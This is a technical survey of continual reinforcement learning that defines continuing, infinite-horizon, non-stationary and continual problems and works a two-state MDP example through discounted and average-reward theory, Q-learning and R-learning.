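# Continual Reinforcement Learning in Changing Environments: Definitions and How It Differs from Infinite-Horizon Decision Problems

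## Agents, environments and four distinctions that are often confused

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for its actions. Continual reinforcement learning deals with problems in which the system would do worse if it ever stopped learning. Some tasks never restart, some have no last step, and some take place in a world whose rules change. These features are distinct from continual learning and from each other, and a problem can have any one of them without the rest, but researchers often treat them as the same thing.

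The *agent* is the decision-maker, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns an *observation* (what the agent can sense) and a *reward* (a number, where higher is better). The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what comes next. The observation can differ from the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many places, and each might require a different action.

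Most theory starts from the easier case in which the agent sees the state. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of such an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions and two rules:

- the *transition dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- the *reward function* $r(s, a)$, the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$.

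"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action settle both. How the agent got there makes no difference.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *stationary policy* depends on the current state but not on the time, so we can write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Total reward can be infinite over an endless run, so theorists either give later rewards less weight (discounting) or use the average reward per step (averaging). The next two sections cover these in turn. An *optimal* policy has the highest possible value in every state. At least one such policy exists in any discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

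The agent usually starts without knowing $P$ or $r$. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure it uses to revise its policy based on experience. A policy is easy to confuse with a learning algorithm, but an agent can react to its environment without learning anything. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on whenever the room falls below 19 degrees responds to the weather all winter without changing its policy.

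Now suppose that the thermostat does learn. It reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures, switches the heating on or off, and loses reward for cold rooms and for fuel burnt. The building and its occupants' habits don't change. Nobody resets the house to an earlier state, and the task has no end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) lists the industrial version, controlling the temperature of a data centre, among tasks that have a single lifetime and no sequence of episodes. Yet after a winter or two the thermostat has learned how fast the rooms warm and lose heat, so it has nothing more to learn and can keep its policy for good.

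So a task can go on forever while the learning in it comes to an end. Four yes-or-no questions pull the features apart.

### Do resets cut the interaction into episodes?

A *reset* is an outside intervention that returns the environment to a starting state. In an episodic task, resets divide the agent's experience into separate trials, and only the reward within each trial matters. Video games are the standard example. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) contrasts video games with inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management, where the designer does not control the environment and so cannot reset it.

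Whether a task is continuing depends on whether resets divide the experience, not simply on whether they occur. Wan and colleagues describe training a robot to walk, with a reset whenever it falls, but with every reward after the fall still counting. A fall then only lowers the reward within one long run, and the robot may do better by walking fast and falling occasionally than by always avoiding falls. They also imagine a house-cleaning robot that asks someone to carry it back to its dock when cables trap it. Both tasks are continuing despite the resets. Conversely, Naik and colleagues call tasks with extremely long episodes "episodic in name only".

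### Is the horizon finite or infinite?

The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards the objective, whereas resets determine whether the agent's experience is split into episodes. The two often go together, and *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the pairing into its definitions, which distinguish "episodic (finite-horizon)" MDPs from "continuing (infinite-horizon)" MDPs. This shorthand is convenient, but the pairing does not always hold.

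*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for stopping a simulation after a set number of steps. The limit may be part of the task, or the task may have no limit and the experimenter restarts the simulation only to give the agent more varied experience. The simulation is reset in both cases, but the horizon differs. One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the limit was part of the task and the agent could see how much time remained, the robot learned to gain some distance by throwing itself forward at the end and falling. When the learning algorithm instead treated the cut-off as an interruption, and credited the agent with the reward it could still have expected from there, training in episodes of only 200 steps produced a robot that hopped for at least a million steps.

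A problem can also have a finite horizon without resets, as when a thermostat controls the temperature of a hall that the owner will demolish in June.

Episodic tasks also differ in whether the length of an episode is fixed and known in advance, which matters for the choice of method. Murphy reserves the term "finite horizon problem" for tasks where it is. Most episodes, such as a conversation with a chatbot, don't have a length set in advance.

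### Do the transition dynamics change?

"Stationary" is easily misread because its settled meaning in probability theory differs from its use here. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares the meanings. A random process is strictly stationary if shifting it in time leaves all its joint probabilities the same. A cold house that is warming up fails this test, since its likely temperature after five minutes differs from its likely temperature after fifty. But the physical rule for how the temperature changes from one minute to the next stays the same. Probability theorists call such a rule time-homogeneous, and Chen and colleagues call an MDP stationary if its rules are of this kind. Wibowo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also uses "non-stationary" more loosely, for any setting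 where relevant parts of the process evolve during the interaction.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out that researchers call such a problem non-stationary when the hidden state behind the payoffs may differ from step to step. The hidden state can differ in this way even if it follows a process that is strictly stationary in the probabilist's sense.

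An environment's state can change constantly while its dynamics stay fixed. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) built a hunting game in which deer move at random whatever the agent does. They call this property "dynamism", measure it by the randomness of the transitions, and treat it separately from the absence of resets. The deer move more often when dynamism is higher, but within any one version of the game, the dynamics are fixed if the probability that a deer moves stays the same throughout.

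Whether an environment changes also depends on what counts as the state. If the thermostat reads only the indoor temperature, the house seems to lose heat at one rate in October and another in January. If it also reads the outdoor temperature, one rule covers both months. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020) describes two corresponding views. In one, parts of the environment depend on time. In the other, the underlying physics is constant, and the agent perceives change because it cannot observe everything. The paper presents the views as complementary. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) makes the stronger claim that any source of change can be treated as an unobserved part of the state, which makes the enlarged problem stationary. If so, one can't say whether an environment changes without specifying the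 state, and the sensible choice is the state the agent actually uses.

### Does the best agent ever stop learning?

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual "if the best agents never stop learning", which they later formalize. Go is their example of a problem that is not continual, because an agent can stop learning once it has mastered the game. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the cleaner example of a checkers engine that has provably solved its game, so further learning could not raise its win rate. The thermostat in the fixed building doesn't face a continual problem either, even though it runs without a break while the checkers engine plays separate games.

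A changing environment does not by itself make a problem continual either. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to park in four layouts, one after another, with 500,000 steps on each. Two of their three algorithms lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the switch to diagonal spaces. But when the layout was chosen at random for each episode, all three algorithms reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on one layout alone. A single fixed policy can therefore handle all four layouts about as well as four separate policies. If no fifth layout appears, an agent could learn that policy and stop learning, so the problem is probably not continual by Abel and colleagues' test, even though the environment is non-stationary.

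Conversely, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that limited computation may force a learner to keep adapting even in a stationary environment. For example, a thermostat that controls a 300-room hotel but has very little memory cannot store good settings for every room in every kind of weather. It may do best by overwriting the previous week's settings each week.

| Case | Do resets divide it? | Horizon | Do the dynamics change? | Can the best agent stop learning? |
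|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | yes | finite | no | yes |
| Thermostat, fixed building | no | infinite | no | yes |
| Thermostat, hall with a demolition date | no | finite | no | yes |
| Parking in four layouts (Nolle and colleagues) | yes | finite | yes | probably |
| Thermostat, building that keeps changing unpredictably | no | infinite | yes | no |
| Thermostat with little memory, large hotel | no | infinite | no | probably not |

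Behdin and colleagues warn that difficulties with a learning method do not make a problem continual. Neural networks, for example, tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones (*catastrophic forgetting*), and over time they can lose the capacity to learn at all (*loss of plasticity*). Forgetting was severe in the parking trials, but that did not make the parking problem continual.

### What the words mean

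Nolle and colleagues would disagree with that verdict on their experiment, because they define continual reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning in non-stationary environments. Their definition is legitimate, since the term has no consensus definition, as Bowling and Elelimy (2025) observe in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* and the literature confirms.

Murphy uses "continual task" for any interaction that could go on forever, which Naik and colleagues and Wan and colleagues call "continuing". Co-Reyes and colleagues describe natural environments as "continual" because they lack a reset. Khetarpal and colleagues give "lifelong" and "non-stationary" as other names for continual reinforcement learning, and report that researchers have also used "multi-task learning" interchangeably with it. Pan and colleagues say that "lifelong" work tends to emphasize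 adapting quickly to new tasks and "continual" work not forgetting old ones, but they then merge the two. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "non-stationary reinforcement learning" as the umbrella term for the others, and notes that people often confuse them. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) uses the term "continual episodic RL", which is a contradiction in Murphy's usage but makes sense in Abel and colleagues' usage.

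From here on, each term has one meaning. *Continuing* and *non-episodic* both describe interaction in one stream, without resets that divide it into trials. *Infinite-horizon* describes only an objective. A *non-stationary* environment is one whose transition dynamics or rewards change over time, relative to the state the agent uses. *Continual* describes a problem in which the best agents never stop learning. The meaning of *lifelong* is too unsettled for the term to be useful. By these definitions, a fair number of papers with "continual" in the title are about continuing tasks or non-stationary environments.

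### A two-state example

One very small MDP will serve for comparing the formulations. It has two states, A and B, and these rules:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | A |
| A | go | 0 | B |
| B | (only one action) | 3 | A |

From a given state, each action always leads to the same next state and the same reward. The agent has a choice only in state A, where it can take a small reward immediately or a larger one a step later. The process never resets, and its rules stay fixed unless a later section changes them. The example does not specify the horizon or how rewards are added up, because those belong to the objective. It closely resembles a problem that Naik and colleagues use, in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other leads to a reward of 2 after five steps. The wait is shorter here to keep the arithmetic simple.

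## Discounted return over an infinite horizon

In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A and always takes earns 1 at every step. An agent that always goes earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on. Both totals grow without limit, which is why discounting gives later rewards less weight. The *discounted return* is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a fixed number that is at least 0 and below 1. If no reward is larger than $R$, the return is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, so it is always finite.

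Sometimes $\gamma$ describes something real. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the examples of impatience, an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and a constant risk that the process ends. If every step carries a probability $1-\gamma$ of being the last, the expected plain total up to the end equals the discounted return of a process that never ends. More often the experimenter simply picks $\gamma$, and the choice can decide which policy is best. Starting from A:

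- always "take" is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$;
- always "go" is worth $3\gamma + 3\gamma^3 + \dots = 3\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$.

The two are equal when $1 + \gamma = 3\gamma$, which gives $\gamma = 1/2$.

| $\gamma$ | Always take | Always go | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.43 | take |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.2 | go |

The agent could also take twice and then go, toss a coin, or consult its whole history, among many other options. One equation is enough to show that none of these is an improvement.

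### The Bellman equation and its single solution

The *Bellman optimality equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the best achievable return from a state, $V^*(s)$, to the best achievable returns from the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In the two-state example this comes to $V^*(A) = \max\{1 + \gamma V^*(A),\ \gamma V^*(B)\}$ and $V^*(B) = 3 + \gamma V^*(A)$. The unknown values appear on both sides, so we can solve for them by guessing the values, computing the right-hand sides, and using the results as the next guess. Repeating this is called *value iteration*. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a first guess of zero for both states, the next guesses for A and B are (1, 3), (2.7, 3.9) and (3.51, 5.43), and they eventually approach 14.2 and 15.8.

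We can see why this works from any starting point by updating two different guesses, where $d$ is the largest gap between them in any state before the update.

1. For a given state and action, the immediate reward is the same under both guesses, so it adds nothing to the gap.
2. The other term is an average over next states. Since the guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their averages differ by at most $d$ too.
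3. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces this to at most $\gamma d$.
4. If the score of each action differs by at most $\gamma d$, then so does the score of the best action.

So each update multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$, which makes the update a *contraction*. The equation therefore cannot have two different solutions. If it did, the update would leave both unchanged, so the largest gap $d$ between them would satisfy $d \le \gamma d$, which is only possible if $d = 0$.

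A solution also exists, because successive guesses change by smaller and smaller amounts and settle on a limit, which the update leaves unchanged. For this to work, the limit must belong to the set of allowed guesses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with the numbers above 0 and up to 1. Halving is a contraction on that set, but repeated halving leads towards 0, which is outside it. Lists of real numbers have no such gap, so the contraction guarantees exactly one solution (*Banach's fixed-point theorem*).

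The argument also shows that after $k$ updates the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest error falls from 15.8 to 13.2, then 11.9, then 10.7. Chen and colleagues show that getting the error below $\varepsilon$ takes at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log(\text{initial error}/\varepsilon)$ updates, regardless of the number of states. For an error of 0.01 in the two-state example, this bound is 74 updates at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 962 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

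### Why a stationary policy is enough

A policy that depends on the agent's whole history can be hard to store and use, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In a discounted MDP, restricting the agent to stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, does not lower the best expected return it can achieve.

After any step, the remaining problem looks like the original one, because the rules are the same and the future is still endless. The weights on the remaining rewards are $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \dots$, which are the original weights multiplied by $\gamma$, and a common factor does not change which policy is best. So if "go" is the best choice in A now, it will be the best choice whenever the agent is in A.

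*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) turns this into a short proof. Let $V$ be the solution of the Bellman equation. No policy can do better than $V$, because whatever action it takes first, its reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state is at most $V$ on average. Repeating this for $n$ steps leaves only a remainder with weight $\gamma^n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. The stationary policy that always picks an action attaining the maximum in the equation achieves $V$. Its value satisfies the same equation with the maximum removed, and $V$ also solves that equation, which has only one solution by the same contraction argument.

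In the two-state example, this means no scheme of any kind beats the better of "always take" and "always go". It also explains why the thermostat in the unchanging building can stop learning once it has found an optimal stationary policy.

A constant discount factor matters as much as constant rules do. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also considers weights that fall as a power of time, which make the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Suppose the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$. An agent that starts in A should choose "take" at steps 1 and 2 and "go" from step 3 onwards, even though A and B have not changed.

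### The effective horizon

Chen and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the *effective horizon* because it indicates how long future rewards stay significant. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 20 steps. Another measure is the number of steps that carry the first half of the total discount weight, which is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, or about 13.5 steps for the same $\gamma$. Rewards beyond either point still count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but later rewards carry 35% of the total weight.

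In the two-state example, the best policy changes at $\gamma = 1/2$, where the effective horizon is two steps, which happens to be the length of the trip to B and back.

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) goes further and classes discounting as a finite-horizon setting that is "often mistakenly considered to have an infinite horizon", because under the risk-of-ending interpretation the process lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. The mathematics is right, but a random ending is very different from a deadline. If the process has survived 50 steps, the expected number remaining is still $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a stationary policy remains optimal. With a known last step, the number remaining would shrink, and the optimal policy would generally depend on it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria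 in reinforcement learning* points out that the interpretation also requires the risk to be the same everywhere. A single $\gamma$ cannot describe a robot that is more likely to break on stairs than on a flat floor.

A larger $\gamma$ gives later rewards more weight, and the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 connects discounting to the average return. But a larger $\gamma$ also makes the problem harder, because most algorithms for discounted MDPs slow down as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows, according to Grand-Clément.

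### Q-learning

Value iteration requires the agent to know $P$ and $r$. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works from experience instead. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes that one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

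The *learning rate* $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the bracketed target. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.5$, and the agent currently estimates B at 3 and "go" at 0. If it goes from A to B, the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, and the estimate for "go" rises to 1.35.

The update target uses the next state the agent reached, whereas the Bellman equation averages over all possible next states. The two agree on average, so each update is a noisy step towards the value that value iteration would assign. The same contraction therefore pulls Q-learning's estimates towards a single fixed point. If the agent updated all its estimates at once without noise, each round would multiply the largest error by at most $1 - \eta(1-\gamma)$. Once the estimates are accurate, choosing the action with the highest $Q$ in each state is an optimal stationary policy.

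All this depends on the agent repeatedly trying every action in every state. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the agent's first action happens not to lead to B, and from then on it always picks the action with the highest estimate. It will never reach B, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it will earn a return of 10 when 14.2 was available. The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time.

Chen and colleagues give guarantees for Q-learning on one unbroken run, without resets. The number of steps needed grows as the least-visited state-action pair becomes rarer, and with the fourth power of the effective horizon. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ can therefore require 10,000 times as many steps for the same accuracy. They describe a problem with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning, with standard learning rates, cannot avoid this fourth-power growth. This is partly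 because Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high.

### Where the argument uses unchanging dynamics

Now let the rules depend on the time, so that $P$ and $r$ become $P_t$ and $r_t$. The best achievable return from a state then depends on the time as well, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r_t(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

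The four steps of the contraction argument still hold when the environment changes, since none of them compares one time with another. But value iteration repeats the same update until its output matches its input, and in a changing environment each time step has its own update. The two sides of the Bellman equation then contain different value functions, and in general no single $V$ satisfies the equation at every time.

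For instance, suppose that the path from A to B closes permanently at step 100 of the two-state example, after which "go" earns nothing and leaves the agent in A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, state A is worth 14.2 at the start, 10.8 at step 99 and 10 from step 100 on. The best action in A is "go" before the closure and "take" after it, so no stationary policy is optimal.

*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) calls the rules in force at one moment a *snapshot*. An agent that plans as if the snapshot at step 99 were permanent will value A at 14.2, when the true value is 10.8. Q-learning has a similar problem because it blends experience from different times into one estimate. After step 100, its estimate for "go" still reflects trips to B that are no longer possible.

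### Adding time to the state

A standard remedy is to treat the pair $(t, s)$ as the state. "A at step 99" and "A at step 100" are then different states, each with its own fixed rules, and $t$ increases by one at every step. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states. If the rewards are bounded, the Bellman equation again has a single solution, and an optimal policy need only depend on $(t, s)$.

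Adding the global time to the state has a serious drawback for a learning agent. As Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026) point out in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, such a state can never recur, so the agent cannot reuse its data. Lecarpentier and Rachelson say that adding time is trivial in episodic tasks, where a reset lets the agent return to the same time step. In a single run, the agent cannot explore along the time axis.

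When time is added to the state, Q-learning with a table of estimates updates the entry for a given time, state and action at most once. The target for that update depends on entries for the next time step, which the agent has not yet updated. If the table starts at zero, the agent therefore records a fraction of the immediate reward and learns nothing about the future. It could do better by assuming that nearby times resemble each other, but this is a further assumption about how the environment changes, which adding time to the state does not provide.

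Periodic change is an exception. If the rules repeat every $N$ steps, the agent only needs to know its position in the cycle, and *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) uses this to build a stationary MDP with $N$ times as many states. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) explains that the best policy with the same period does as well as any more general one. A thermostat in a building with a regular daily routine could read a 24-hour clock and meet "18 degrees at 7 a.m." many times in a winter. With one decision per hour, its table would be 24 times larger than without the clock, and any given entry could come up at most once a day.

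### Discount factors that vary

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to environments where the rules and the discount factor both change. Their discount factor $\gamma_{t+1}(s,a,s')$ can depend on the time and on the transition. It can exceed 1 at some steps, which they motivate with Japan's years of negative interest rates. A single update may then enlarge errors. To keep returns finite, Chen and Allen bound the total weight of future rewards and require the product of the largest discount factors over successive steps to shrink to zero. Updates therefore still contract errors over long stretches.

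Under these conditions they recover much of the classical theory in time-indexed form. An optimal policy exists that involves no randomness, although it may depend on the time. The optimal values satisfy

$$Q^*_t(s,a) = \bar r_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma_{t+1}(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*_{t+1}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\bar r_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward and the expectation is over the next state $s'$. Any values that satisfy the equation at all times are optimal. If the rules and the discount factors do not depend on time, and the factors stay below 1, the optimal values stop depending on time too. The agent can then take its optimal choices from any one moment and use them forever, which is the classical result.

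Computing the values is harder. There is no single function to iterate towards, so Chen and Allen cut the future off at some step $H$ and work backwards. The error at any given time approaches zero as $H$ grows, but the table of values grows in proportion to $H$, and they need to know the rules for every step up to $H$ in advance.

Their version of Q-learning does not need to know the rules. They tested it on a grid of 24 cells where gusts push a robot back unless it crosses each windy column at the right moment. Ordinary Q-learning, which seeks one best action per cell, failed to improve, while the time-indexed version found the shortest route, which takes 12 steps. This is good evidence that the agent needs a clock, but weaker evidence that the method copes with change in general, because the wind repeats every six steps. A six-position clock would have been enough, and its table would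 need only about a thirtieth as many entries as one covering the full 200-step episodes.

The robot also had many episodes to practise in, and the convergence proof depends on this. The proof assumes that the agent visits every reachable combination of time, state and action infinitely often, which is impossible in a run without resets. To learn by this method that the path to B closes at step 100, an agent would have to experience the closure many times.

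## Average return over an infinite horizon

The alternative to discounting is to give every step the same weight and divide the total reward by the number of steps. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, the *average return*, or *gain*, is

$$g^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

In the two-state example, "always take" has a gain of 1 and "always go" has a gain of 1.5, so "always go" is better, and the comparison doesn't require a discount factor. The starting state doesn't affect the gain. An agent that starts in B receives its first reward of 3 one step sooner, but the effect on the average approaches zero as $T$ grows.

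### Bias and the optimality equation

The head start still matters for choosing actions. "Go" earns no reward in A and is useful only because it leads to B, so the agent needs to know how much better it is to be in B. The *bias* $h(s)$ measures this. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected sum, over the whole run, of each reward minus the gain.

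Under "always go", these differences are 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and so on for an agent that starts in B. Their running total alternates between 1.5 and 0, which averages 0.75. From A, the running total alternates between −1.5 and 0, which averages −0.75. So B is worth 1.5 more than A. Only this gap affects decisions, so we can add 0.75 to both averages, which gives a bias of 0 at A and 1.5 at B.

The best gain $g^*$ and the matching bias satisfy the *average-return optimality equation*:

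$$g^* + h(s) = \max_a \big\{ r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\,h(s') \mid s, a\,] \big\},$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$. This is the Bellman equation without $\gamma$ and with the gain added on the left. For the two-state example it becomes $g^* + h(A) = \max\{1 + h(A),\ h(B)\}$ and $g^* + h(B) = 3 + h(A)$. Set $h(A) = 0$, so that $h(B) = 3 - g^*$. If "take" were best in A, $g^*$ would be 1 and $h(B)$ would be 2, but then "go" would score 2 and beat it. So "go" is best, which gives $g^* = h(B) = 1.5$. "Take" scores only 1 in A, half a unit less than "go". That is the price of a single "take": it earns 1 but delays everything else by a step, and a step is worth 1.5.

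Without $\gamma$ to shrink the difference between two sets of estimates, the value iteration update is no longer a contraction, and the estimates may not converge. Starting from zero, the first five updates give A and B the values (1, 3), (3, 4), (4, 6), (6, 7) and (7, 9). Both values grow forever, and the difference between them alternates between 2 and 1 instead of converging to 1.5. Subtracting a common amount from both after each update stops the growth, and moving only halfway towards each new estimate stops the alternation.

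### Which states the agent can reach

A discounted Bellman equation has a solution for any transition probabilities. But the average-return equation has one only if the best achievable gain is the same from every starting state, because it uses a single number $g^*$ for all states.

Suppose that A has a third action, "leave", which leads to a state C where the agent earns 0 forever. The best gain is now 1.5 from A or B and 0 from C, so no single $g^*$ applies to every state. Even if we let the gain vary by state, a learning agent can't find out where "leave" goes without trying it. If C yields 0, trying it once loses the agent 1.5 per step forever. But if the agent never tries it, it would do badly in an environment where C yields 5 per step. No agent with a single run can do well in both environments. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon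 Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, therefore require, at minimum, that the best gain be the same from every state.

Theorists use several conditions for this:

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Under every stationary policy, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts | The two-state example |
| Communicating | From every state, some policy reaches every other state | The same, with an extra action "wait" that stays in B for 0 |
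| Weakly communicating | The states form a communicating group, plus states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy | The same, with a start-up state that leads to A |

The "wait" action shows how the first two conditions differ. An agent that takes in A and waits in B has a gain of 1 or 0, depending on where it starts, so the MDP is not unichain. But an agent can always travel instead, and the best gain is 1.5 from both states. The weakly communicating condition is the broadest of the three and is enough to make the best gain the same from every starting state, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The trap at C violates it. Pla and colleagues, however, use "unichain" for the stricter condition that every policy keeps returning to every state. The two-state example fails this condition because an agent that always takes never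 returns to B.

These conditions can be hard to verify. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard even when all its transition probabilities are known. Adding a record of the past to the state can also make some states unreachable from others. For example, if a thermostat's state includes a flag for whether the boiler has ever overheated, no policy can clear the flag once it is set. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study agents that must satisfy rules about their whole history and so keep a record of their progress in the state. They had to design these records specially so that every state stayed reachable.

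### R-learning

*R-learning* adapts Q-learning to the average return. Anton Schwartz introduced it in 1993, without a convergence proof, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) recount in *EVAL*. The agent keeps a table $Q(s,a)$, which now estimates bias, and one extra number $\rho$, which estimates the gain. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it makes two changes, which Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*:

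$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r - \rho + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \beta\,\Big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \rho\Big].$$

The agent makes the second change only when it chose the action that looked best, because its random actions would otherwise lower $\rho$ below the gain of the policy it is learning.

Suppose an agent has chosen "take" for a long time, so that $\rho = 1$ and the estimates are 0 for both actions in A and 2 for B. It now goes from A to B. With $\eta = 0.5$, the target for "go" is $0 - 1 + 2 = 1$, and its estimate rises to 0.5, above the estimate for "take". The target for $\rho$ is $0 + 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the estimated gain rises to 1.05. The updates balance when $\rho = 1.5$ and the estimates for "go", "take" and B are 0, −0.5 and 1.5, which solve the optimality equation.

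Having two learning rates to tune is a recognized weakness. Later algorithms have stronger theoretical support, and *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) analyzes the convergence of a family of algorithms under the broadest condition in the table above.

### From discounted value to gain

The two objectives are closely related. Write each reward as the gain plus a difference from the gain. The discounted sum of the constant part is $g/(1-\gamma)$, and the discounted sum of the differences approaches the bias as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When the gain does not depend on the starting state,

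$$V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) = \frac{g^{\pi}}{1-\gamma} + h^{\pi}(s) + e_\gamma^{\pi}(s),$$

where the error $e_\gamma^{\pi}(s)$ vanishes in the limit. The expansion fixes which version of the bias to use: the one that averages to zero over the run, which is −0.75 at A and 0.75 at B. For "always go", starting from A:

| $\gamma$ | Gain term | Bias | Error | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 2 |
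| 0.9 | 15 | −0.75 | −0.04 | 14.21 |
| 0.99 | 150 | −0.75 | −0.004 | 149.25 |

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the gain term becomes much larger than the other terms. A policy with a higher gain therefore has a higher discounted value once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. If two policies have equal gain, the one with the higher bias has the higher discounted value.

This leads to a criterion named after the statistician David Blackwell. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline why a finite MDP always has one. The discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the difference between two policies' values can change sign only finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their ranking stays the same once $\gamma$ is past the last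 sign change. In the two-state example, the value of "go" minus the value of "take", starting from A, is $(2\gamma - 1)/(1-\gamma^2)$. This is positive for every $\gamma$ between $1/2$ and 1, so "always go" is Blackwell-optimal.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the best possible gain, but the converse is false. Suppose the start-up state in the earlier table offers two actions, both leading to A, and one of them gives a reward of 100. A Blackwell-optimal policy collects the 100, but a policy that leaves it can have the same average return, because the agent passes through the start-up state only once and the 100 has no effect on the gain.

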